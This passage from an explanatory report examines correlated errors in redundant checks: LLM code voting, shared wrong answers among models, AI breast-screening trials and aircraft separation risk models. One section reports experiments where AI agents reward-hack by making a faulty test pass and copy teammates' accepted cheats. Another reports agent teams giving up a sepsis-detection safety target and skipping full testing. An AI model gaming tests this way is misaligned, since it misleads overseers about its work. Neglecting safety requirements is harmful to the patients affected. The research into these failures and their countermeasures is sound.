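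The agents wrote better programs than the students on average, yet voting reduced the students' failures by a factor of about 18 and the agents' by only 3. The two experiments used different inputs and reference programs, and a single mistake largely determines the agents' figure. Another problem might have given a different ratio.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On average, 65.9% of pairs of the remaining programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows, the figure was 71.8%. Programs by different models looked less alike than programs by the same model,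 but they still tended to fail the same tests.

A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, a vote of three programs did so 90% of the time, and a vote of five 91%. Voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only about a quarter when all the voters came from one model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

Groups from a single model were nevertheless right slightly more often than mixed groups, at 92 to 94%, probably because the best models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests. Adding weak checks for the sake of variety is of limited use. Nogueira and colleagues chose problems that were neither very easy nor very hard for AI, and their models are no longer the strongest, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

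### When models give the same wrong answer

When two programs fail the same test, a system that compares their outputs will detect a problem if the outputs differ, but not if both programs give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

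Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be because developers have removed many of the errors peculiar to each model, leaving those that are hard for any model to avoid. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar possibility in conventional software, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

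Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had more distinctive patterns of failure, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result. But Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers matched, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests, after adjusting for how many tests each one failed. It is not yet clear whether better models will be better or worse at catching each other's errors.

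Kim and colleagues also used one model to mark the answers of others. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their correct answers wrong. Companies that use one AI model to review code written by another could have the same problem.

Forecasts are another way to measure shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Spiro cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

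Part of the models' correlation comes from the measure itself. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if all they shared was ignorance of the outcome. The human figures also come from a different study and may not be comparable. Even so, a correlation this high means that consulting several models cancels out little of their error. The average correlation for the three pairs was 0.77. At that level, averaging three equally good forecasts removes about 15% of the variance in the error, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent.

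### Whether shared difficulty counts

Much of the agreement between models may reflect how hard the questions are. If two models answer every easy question correctly and often fail on hard ones, their errors will coincide more than their overall accuracy predicts, even if nothing else links them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues, including Garg, had used. They used a method from educational testing to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then calculated how much correlation remained after accounting for these. The remaining correlation was much weaker, and for some pairs of models it was slightly negative.

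Their second experiment showed that this adjustment can also hide real shared failures. The method estimates how hard a question is from the models' answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, the correlation almost disappeared. It returned as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

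Shared difficulty is a danger to anyone who relies on two checks, whether or not it counts as correlation. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula measures it. In the earlier example, an analyst who allowed for difficulty would find no correlation, because each check misses one in ten of the hard cases regardless of what the other does. Yet 1 case in 1,000 would still get past both checks. Anyone who had cut a safety margin on the assumption of 1 in 10,000 would have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

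The reason for the overlap matters when choosing a remedy. When a tumour barely shows on an X-ray, another reader of the same image, human or AI, may not help, but a different kind of scan might. If a case is hard only for AI models, a person may well catch what they miss.

### Agents that influence one another

In all the experiments so far, the programs or models worked separately. AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so one agent's failure can cause another's.

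*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on reward hacking, which means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to write code that treated test inputs as special cases, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

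Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When the record included a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. As a rough illustration, if two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat about once in 200 tries. If the second agent cheated 94% of the time after seeing the first agent's cheat accepted, both would cheat about once in 15 tries.

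Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well. Vaid also tested other countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the record, with the cheat still marked as accepted | 96% | 93% |
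| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unmarked | 64% | 21% |
| Two such warnings, in a separate experiment | 76% | 3% |

Warnings in the chat worked best, but their timing mattered. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then. Nobody has tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

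Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from 11% to 30% of agents over three rounds, but no agent cheated when the same networks moved on to a second problem. How far cheating spreads evidently depends on the model and the task.

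Agents can also fail together because each leaves a problem for another to deal with. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders at emergencies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No software could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

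The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, less likely to discover that it would miss patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. In a statistical analysis that relied on another AI model's reading of the agents' transcripts, these differences together accounted for 84% of the gap.

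The pattern was weaker in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The gaps ranged from 3 points, for Mythos Preview, to 17, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference.

Adding reviews did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help either.

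Results improved most when the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and one agent also took responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams' results back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it came close for every model except Claude Opus 4.6. Other companies' models, or teams whose goals do not conflict, might respond differently.

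### Whether people make different mistakes

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that AI makes a good check on people because it fails for different reasons than they do. People get tired, and they overlook things while concentrating on something else. Radpour calculates that a person who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI that spots 70% would together miss 6%. This figure is 20% multiplied by 30%, which assumes that their misses are independent. If the AI missed every hazard that the person missed, the pair would miss 20%, the same as the person alone.

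Experiments on image recognition provide more direct evidence. In 2020 Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann reported that neural networks with different designs tended to misidentify the same pictures, while their errors overlapped with people's little more than would be expected by chance. Those networks were much simpler than current AI models, and the task was to recognise everyday objects.

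The launch-interceptor experiments fit this pattern only loosely. Voting helped the students' programs more than the agents', which suggests that people's mistakes were more varied. But nobody ran both sets of programs on the same inputs, so the results do not show how often a student and an agent would have failed together. Both groups also had trouble with geometry, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the problem itself.

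Language models learn from human writing and may pick up human errors from it. Spiro compared average errors by topic and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' errors and those in human forecasts from before the release of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only five topics and the correlation for later questions was −0.28.

A person and a language model plausibly share fewer errors than two language models do, but this is largely untested. Breast-screening programmes that replace one of two human readers with AI rely on a similar assumption, that the AI will catch cancers the remaining reader misses. Any advantage from pairing a person with an AI shrinks if the person sees the AI's answer first and tends to accept it, because the person then repeats the AI's mistakes.

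## Trials that replaced a second human reader with AI

Breast screening trials have paired a person with an AI on far more cases than any of these experiments did. In several trials, the AI took over some or all of a second human reader's work.

### Why programmes use two readers

Breast screening uses X-rays, called mammograms, to look for cancer in women without symptoms. It typically finds 5 to 8 cancers per 1,000 women, so most of the images are normal and readers can overlook a small or faint tumour. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study, notes that radiologists interpret hundreds of mammograms a week. Germany's programme, like many others in Europe, therefore has two radiologists read each mammogram independently.

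Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for breast screening every three years. Two readers each decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. If they disagree, other readers make the final decision, a step called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases where both readers want a recall. In Sweden, readers can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look at it again.

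The second reader is not always an independent check. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers five NHS screening services, and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Double reading also takes more of radiologists' time, and the UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs.

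An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round. If a programme drops a reader and misses more cancers as a result, interval cancers should rise. The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable guide, because it also rises when readers find more tumours that would never have caused harm. But interval cancers take years to count, and some grow so fast that no reader could have seen them at the previous screening.

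### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening, and analysed the results of 105,915. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported screening worked. A commercial AI product called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which readers were supposed to display only after looking at the images themselves.

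Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
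| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, yet found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, in this case 20%. To meet that standard, the interval cancer rate with AI had to be less than 1.2 times the rate without it, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, which only just met the requirement. The result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not establish that AI reduces them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*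 gives a difference equivalent to 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a confidence interval from 70 fewer to 28 more.

This trial is the strongest evidence so far that an organisation can reduce a human check without harm. It randomly assigned which women had the second reader, then followed them to see which cancers screening had missed. Only comparing the AI's opinions with radiologists' would have left out any cancer that both overlooked.

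The trial reduced the number of people reading each image, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, and decided whether to recall the woman. The radiologists often disagreed with the AI. They had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

MASAI removed the second reader for about 92% of the women in the AI group and gave the remaining reader a risk score and, for higher scores, marks on the image. Because it made both changes together, the result supports replacing a second reader with this kind of help, but it gives no reason to think that one reader without help would do as well as two.

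Readers could see the AI's risk score as they worked. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to influence them, so that they would recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers with high scores. But if the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, the only person who reads that image has a reason to be less suspicious of it, and may miss the cancer because of the AI's mistake. This did not raise the number of interval cancers in MASAI on average, but it could matter more if the AI's scores became less accurate.

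The trial also kept double reading as a fallback. The AI failed to process 342 examinations because of software faults, and those women received ordinary double reading. Radiologists did about 1.15 readings per woman in the AI group and 2.07 in the other, so their workload would rise by about 80% if the AI stopped working altogether. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would find it hard to provide double reading for everyone at once. Waymo's remote workers faced a similar surge in San Francisco, but a mammogram is less urgent than a car at a dark junction and can wait a few days for a reader.

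### AI in place of the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a different arrangement, in which the AI replaces the second reader for nearly every woman and its decision counts as the second reading. They used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, of which 45,602 were suitable, and the study did not affect the women's care. One version of the workflow used both original readers' decisions. The other replaced the second reader's decision with that of an AI system built by Google, which also took part in the study. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases as they would in normal work.

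The study counted every cancer found within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening. By this strict standard, the workflow with AI caught 49.2% of cancers and the workflow with two human readers caught 48.0%. The non-inferiority margin was five percentage points, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.7 points worse with AI to 3.2 points better. The workflow with AI was also slightly better at correctly clearing women without cancer.

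The number of ordinary readings fell by 46%, after allowing for women whose images the AI could not handle. Arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283 because the AI and the first reader disagreed more often than two people did. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total time still fell by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies of several arrangements and reached a less favourable view. It found that cancer detection was about the same with AI as without it, but warned that replacing a second reader may simply shift the work to arbitration.

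Arbitration also discarded most of the AI's early warnings. The next table shows the share of cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged and the share still marked for recall after arbitration.

| When the cancer came to light | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
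| Between screening rounds | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The two people score 100% in the first row because it covers the cancers that the original readers found. In the other two rows, the person and the AI together flagged more than twice as many cancers as the two people did, but after arbitration the advantage was only about three percentage points.

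The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were later found to have it. They had good reasons to distrust it. The AI also recalled 3,124 women without cancer whose cases went to arbitration, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them. The cancer's location was on record for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of them, the AI had marked only the wrong areas, and for another 20 it had marked the cancer along with harmless areas. Three quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones but the AI could not. An arbitrator might reasonably dismiss a suspicious area that had looked the same three years before.

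Kelly and colleagues ran the same AI system on images from 115,973 women and compared pairs of human readers with pairs of one human and the AI, before arbitration. The human-AI pairs flagged 231 cancers that the human pairs missed, and missed 40 that the human pairs flagged, so human and AI errors are far from identical. The AI also recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader, which explains part of the gain because a reader who recalls more women will usually catch more cancers. A differing second opinion is useful only if the people who settle the disagreement can tell when to believe it.

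### How people respond to the AI's marks

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists would accept whatever an AI suggested or ignore it. Four radiologists acted as second readers, each reviewing mammograms from 220 women on which the first reader, either the AI or another radiologist, had already marked suspicious areas. The researchers randomly assigned who had made the marks and whether the second reader knew.

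The second readers were more critical of the AI's readings than of their colleagues'. For equally accurate first readings, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI. Knowing who had made the marks also raised the share of the first reader's errors that second readers corrected, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

This is reassuring about one danger, that people will accept an AI's false alarms without scrutiny. It is less reassuring about missed cancers, because the advantage came mainly from removing marks on healthy tissue. The first reader, human or AI, missed a cancer 52 times across all the readings, and the second reader found it in only 20 of those cases. Second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks, all from the AI. They may have stopped taking its marks seriously after seeing so many false ones.

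Final decisions were less accurate overall when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. A different threshold for flagging mammograms might have changed that. About four in ten of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms to consult. Readers who expect to find cancer so often are probably more alert than usual, so the comparison between AI and human marks is more informative than the correction rates.

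### One version, one period, one average

MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of one product between April 2021 and December 2022, with 16 radiologists and mammograms from one manufacturer's machines. The interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman was screened. Any trial that waits for interval cancers will have a similar delay, and by then many clinics will be using newer software.

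A newer version may well be better, but a trial of the old version cannot confirm it. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared versions of one AI model in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*, the update gave its highest score to a larger share of the cancers found at screening, but there was no such change for interval cancers, the ones a second reader most needs to catch.

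Results also differ between products and places. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, AI replaced one of two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the ratio of cancers found with AI to cancers found without it as 1.04, with a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.09. It advises against averaging such trials because they addressed different questions. In an evaluation at an NHS unit in Derby, the AI recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers than human readers did, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*. A British trial of several AI products, with 660,000 women and a planned start in autumn 2025, should show how much the results depend on the product.

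An average can also hide a weakness in a small group. In MASAI, screening found more cancers of most types in the AI group, but it found only 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the other group. This may be chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23. In the London study, the share of cancers caught on images from Siemens machines was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI workflow than with two human readers. That comparison includes only 35 cancers, but only 0.9% of the AI's training images came from Siemens machines, which make up about 16% of the NHS's machines.

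A trial measures only the errors that occur while it is running. If something that disrupts the AI's reading of every image happens once in ten years, a 20-month trial will probably miss it, and the trial's average error rate won't reflect that risk.

### A software update to the X-ray machines

A study led by Clarisse de Vries recorded a change of this kind in north-east Scotland when it ran a commercial AI tool called Mia on 55,916 past screenings from 2016 to 2019. Mia gives each set of mammograms a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold. At its maker's original threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. According to the University of Glasgow, the study's results now appear in international guidelines on buying and monitoring AI for radiology.

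The maker then calculated a threshold for the local machines, but Mia's recall rate still jumped on four of the five, on a different date for each. The dates matched an update to the machines' software, and nobody had changed Mia.

| | Monthly recall rate before the update | Monthly recall rate after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3 to 13.2% | 23.8 to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8 to 6.9% | 2.5 to 7.9% |

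Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) report in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* that the update had changed the sharpness of the images in a way that people could hardly see. The human readers carried on much as before, but the AI responded differently to images from every updated machine. The team could see what was happening because the service updated its four machines one by one rather than all at once.

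Once the team used separate thresholds for the old and new software, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%. On the images not used to set the thresholds, it flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, while the first reader flagged 261. So the AI could still recognise cancer, but its scores were not comparable between the old and new software.

Such changes are probably common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines and found two to seven software versions in use on each model. They also note that a clinic sometimes cannot reverse an update that turns out to harm the AI's performance.

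Because the scores rose in this case, arbitrators would have faced about three times as many AI recalls as usual if Mia had been the second reader, but they could have rejected most of the false alarms. An update that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because fewer cases would go to arbitration and the service would appear to be running more smoothly. In a system like MASAI's, cancers that should have gone to two readers would go to one, with a low score attached.

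### Monitoring for a shift

The simplest safeguard is to track how often the AI recommends recall, separately for each machine. Suppose a machine examines 250 women a week and the AI normally recommends recall for 10% of them. The weekly number of recommendations will usually fall between about 16 and 34. If an update raises the rate to 30%, the number jumps to about 75, which anyone checking the figures will notice within days. If the service tracks only the total for five such machines, the same fault in one of them raises the overall rate from 10% to 14%, which is easier to mistake for ordinary variation. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) describes a formal version of this method, borrowed from factories, which sets limits on normal variation and treats anything outside them as a warning; these limits need to cover falls as well as rises.

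Kelly and colleagues used a check like this when they ran Google's system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They aimed for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. They had set the thresholds using images from 2016, and by 2023 both the machines and the readers' habits had changed. New thresholds lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%, which left the second service well above the target. A silent run like this can reveal a shift in recall rates before it affects patients, and a service could repeat it after each update.

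Detecting the Scottish problem required testing the AI on new images from the updated machines. Retesting it on a fixed set of old mammograms would have produced the same scores as before, because neither the images nor the AI had changed.

Recall rates would barely change if the AI began missing many cancers, because cancers are so rare. Suppose 8 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI recalls 100 women, including 7 of those 8. If a fault made it miss 4 of the 7, recalls would fall only from 100 to 96. To notice the fault, the service would need to know which cancers the AI had missed. A person who reads the same images provides this information within weeks, as biopsies confirm the cancers that the person found and the AI did not. Without that reader, many of the missed cancers would be discovered only as interval cancers, months or years later.

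The second reader therefore also provided data about the first, although nobody introduced double reading to monitor software. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the same difficulty for AI that would clear chest X-rays without a human reader, since the usual audits compare one reader's reports with another's. It suggests having radiologists report on a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

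A breast-screening programme could similarly keep full double reading for a random 5% of women. If it screened 100,000 women a year, the sample would include 5,000 women and, at the rate in MASAI's control group, about 25 cancers found at screening. If the AI gave low scores to 15 of those cancers, staff would know that something was badly wrong, but 25 cancers would be too few to reliably detect a small decline in the AI's performance.

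## Aircraft separation: what flight records can show

Air traffic regulators get less feedback than screening programmes, which eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed. Collisions between airliners are so rare that many years can pass without one, even where aircraft fly too close together. Since 1997, regulators have nevertheless at least halved two of the main distances required between aircraft, relying on mathematical models and reports of smaller errors.

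### What the distances allow for

Air traffic rules set separation minima in three directions: above and below an aircraft, to its sides, and ahead and behind.

Much of the vertical distance between aircraft allows for instrument error and weather. Altimeters calculate height from air pressure and become less accurate at high altitude. Autopilots can drift from the assigned height, and turbulence can throw an aircraft up or down. Human errors such as a pilot mishearing an instruction or a controller forgetting to pass one on instead leave the aircraft flying steadily at the wrong height.

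The horizontal distances allow for navigation errors and the time it takes to notice them. Radar does not reach across oceans, and Aviation Today (2019) reported that controllers received position reports from aircraft over the Atlantic only every 14 minutes. The old distances could absorb drift, but they gave controllers little chance to catch a blunder. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 112 nautical miles (nm) between reports. If it turned 30 degrees off course just after one, it would cross a 23 nm gap to the next track in less than six minutes.

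Once a controller notices a problem, reaching the pilot takes time too. Over many oceans, controllers and pilots exchange text messages by data link. One standard requires 95% of these exchanges to finish within 180 seconds, including the pilot's response, and the technical part alone to take no more than 120 seconds in 95% of cases. Even though the exchange is between two people, the standard allows more time for the equipment than for the pilot. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, said in its *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting of the Regional Airspace Safety Monitoring Advisory* (2026) that all the Asia-Pacific regions supplying data met both requirements in 2025.

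Automating the controller's decisions, or flying airliners with one pilot as some manufacturers have proposed, would change who makes human errors and who catches them. Neither change would make altimeters more accurate or reduce turbulence.

### Two reductions

Above 29,000 feet, aircraft used to fly at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. According to the contractor CSSI's guide, *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)*, ICAO and its member states first halved this minimum to 1,000 feet in March 1997, over the North Atlantic between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. Other regions followed. The change made room for more aircraft at the heights where they burn least fuel. Aircraft need approval to use the smaller distance, and monitoring agencies check how accurately they hold their height.

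ICAO's target for the change is no more than 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from the loss of vertical separation, according to *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026), a set of training slides from the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency. Under the target, no more than 2.5 of those may result from errors in the aircraft's height-keeping equipment.

The second reduction came after satellites began picking up ADS-B, a signal in which each aircraft broadcasts its own position. Three air traffic providers began a trial over the North Atlantic in March 2019. *New separation standard permanently adopted over the North Atlantic*, from the British provider NATS, reported that the distance between aircraft following one another fell from 40 nm to 14. According to AIN's *Reduced Spacing ADS-B Trials To Start in NAT Airspace* (2019), the 14 nm minimum applied to aircraft on the same track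 or on tracks that met at less than 45 degrees, and the minimum was 17 nm for wider angles below 90 degrees. In October 2019 the providers also cut the sideways distance from 23 nm to 19, according to ADS (2019). They made the reduced standards permanent in November 2020.

Controllers and pilots kept their jobs in both cases. Better instruments justified reducing the separation, and the second reduction also came with a new way for controllers to catch errors. An aircraft that turns 30 degrees off course towards a track 19 nm away takes almost five minutes to reach it. A controller who sees the turn promptly can use most of that time to intervene, so the smaller separation with surveillance may well be safer than the larger one without it.

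Reduced separation becomes a problem when surveillance fails. Two aircraft 14 nm apart would need 78 minutes to restore the old 40 nm if the one in front flew 20 knots faster than the one behind. Controllers would probably send one of them to a different height instead, but they might have to do this for many aircraft at once and with poor communications. According to Patrick's *NAT actions on GNSS RFI*, interference with satellite navigation can degrade an aircraft's navigation over the ocean, remove the aircraft from the controller's screen or show it in the wrong place, and break its data link. The reduced distances depend on navigation, surveillance and the data link, and a single jammed signal can affect all three together.

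### The collision-risk model

Engineers estimate the risk with a model named after Peter Reich, who developed it in the 1960s. The model treats each aircraft as a rectangular box. Two boxes collide when they overlap lengthways, sideways and vertically at the same moment. The Australian agency gives this version for aircraft flying in the same direction on parallel tracks:

N = E × (λ_x / d_x) × p_y × p_z × (u_x / 2λ_x + u_y / 2λ_y + u_z / 2λ_z)

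The symbols mean:

- N: the expected number of collisions per flight hour
- E: occupancy, the average number of other aircraft that pass within the distance d_x of a given aircraft
- λ_x, λ_y and λ_z: an aircraft's length, width and height
- p_y and p_z: the probabilities that two aircraft overlap sideways and vertically
- u_x, u_y and u_z: their relative speeds in the three directions

The first part, E × λ_x / d_x, is the chance that another aircraft overlaps this one lengthways at any given moment. Multiplying by p_y and p_z gives the chance that the two overlap in every direction. The bracket turns this chance into a rate. If an aircraft spends a tenth of its time passing others, and each pass lasts one minute, it makes six passes an hour. For the same total time in overlap, shorter overlaps mean more separate events.

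Suppose E is 2, d_x is 120 nm, and each aircraft is 0.03 nm (56 m) long and wide and 0.01 nm high. With relative speeds of 18, 3 and 1 knots, the formula reduces to N = 0.2 × p_y × p_z. To keep N below 2.5 per billion, p_y × p_z must stay below 1.25 in 100 million. If the aircraft overlap sideways 5% of the time, the probability of vertical overlap must stay below 1 in 4 million. If they hold their tracks so well that they overlap sideways half the time, that limit falls to 1 in 40 million.

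This equation covers *technical risk*, which comes from altimeters and other height-keeping equipment. For *operational risk*, which comes from aircraft flying at heights where controllers do not expect them, the agencies use reports of large height deviations, meaning those of 300 feet or more. Analysts add up the minutes aircraft spent at unprotected heights and the flight levels they crossed, then multiply each total by the estimated risk per minute or per crossing. They calculate the risk from same-direction and opposite-direction traffic separately, because aircraft meeting head-on close at about 960 knots.

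An exercise in the agency's slides describes a typical report. One control centre told its neighbour to expect an aircraft at 31,000 feet, then moved it to 33,000 feet without telling the neighbour. The aircraft reached the boundary at 03:40, an alert showed the discrepancy, and the receiving controller phoned the other centre a minute later. No other aircraft was too close.

### What the monitors found

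In the next table, the totals for Asia and the Pacific come from ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026). The figures for the smaller areas, which are included in the Asian total, come from the report of the regional meeting. All figures are fatal accidents per billion flight hours in 2025.

| Airspace | Technical risk | Operational risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.55 |
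| Chinese airspace | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Indonesian airspace | 0.15 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Australia and nearby islands | 0.10 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Pacific | 0.22 | 5.45 | 5.67 |
| Target | 2.5 | no separate limit | 5 |

The Pacific just missed its target, after a total of 15.53 the year before. ICAO's *North Atlantic Annual Safety Report* put the North Atlantic's vertical risk at 33.1 in 2024, up from 20.3 in 2023 and more than six times the target. ICAO's *NAT ASR 2025* reported an improvement in 2025, when sideways risk met its target for the first time since 2021.

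These figures do not show that halving the vertical distance was a mistake. The cut most directly increased the equipment risk, which is well within its limit throughout the table. Most of the risk comes from errors that put two aircraft at the same height, and a 2,000-foot rule does not protect an aircraft that is already at another's level.

The most common error is a faulty handover between control centres, like the one in the exercise. Human errors in handovers accounted for 56% of large height deviations in Asia and 48% in the Pacific. Malaysia's aviation authority (CAAM) warned controllers about these errors in *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025).

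Equipment causes far fewer handover errors than people do, but one equipment failure lasted much longer than the average human error. In the Pacific, 70 human errors put aircraft at unprotected heights for a total of 166 minutes, an average of 2.4 minutes each. A single equipment or technical failure added 64 minutes, a sixth of the year's total from all causes. One event proves little, and in Asia 12 such failures added only 4 minutes in total. Still, a broken link may stay broken for an hour, while someone who forgets a message can correct the mistake as soon as a colleague asks about it.

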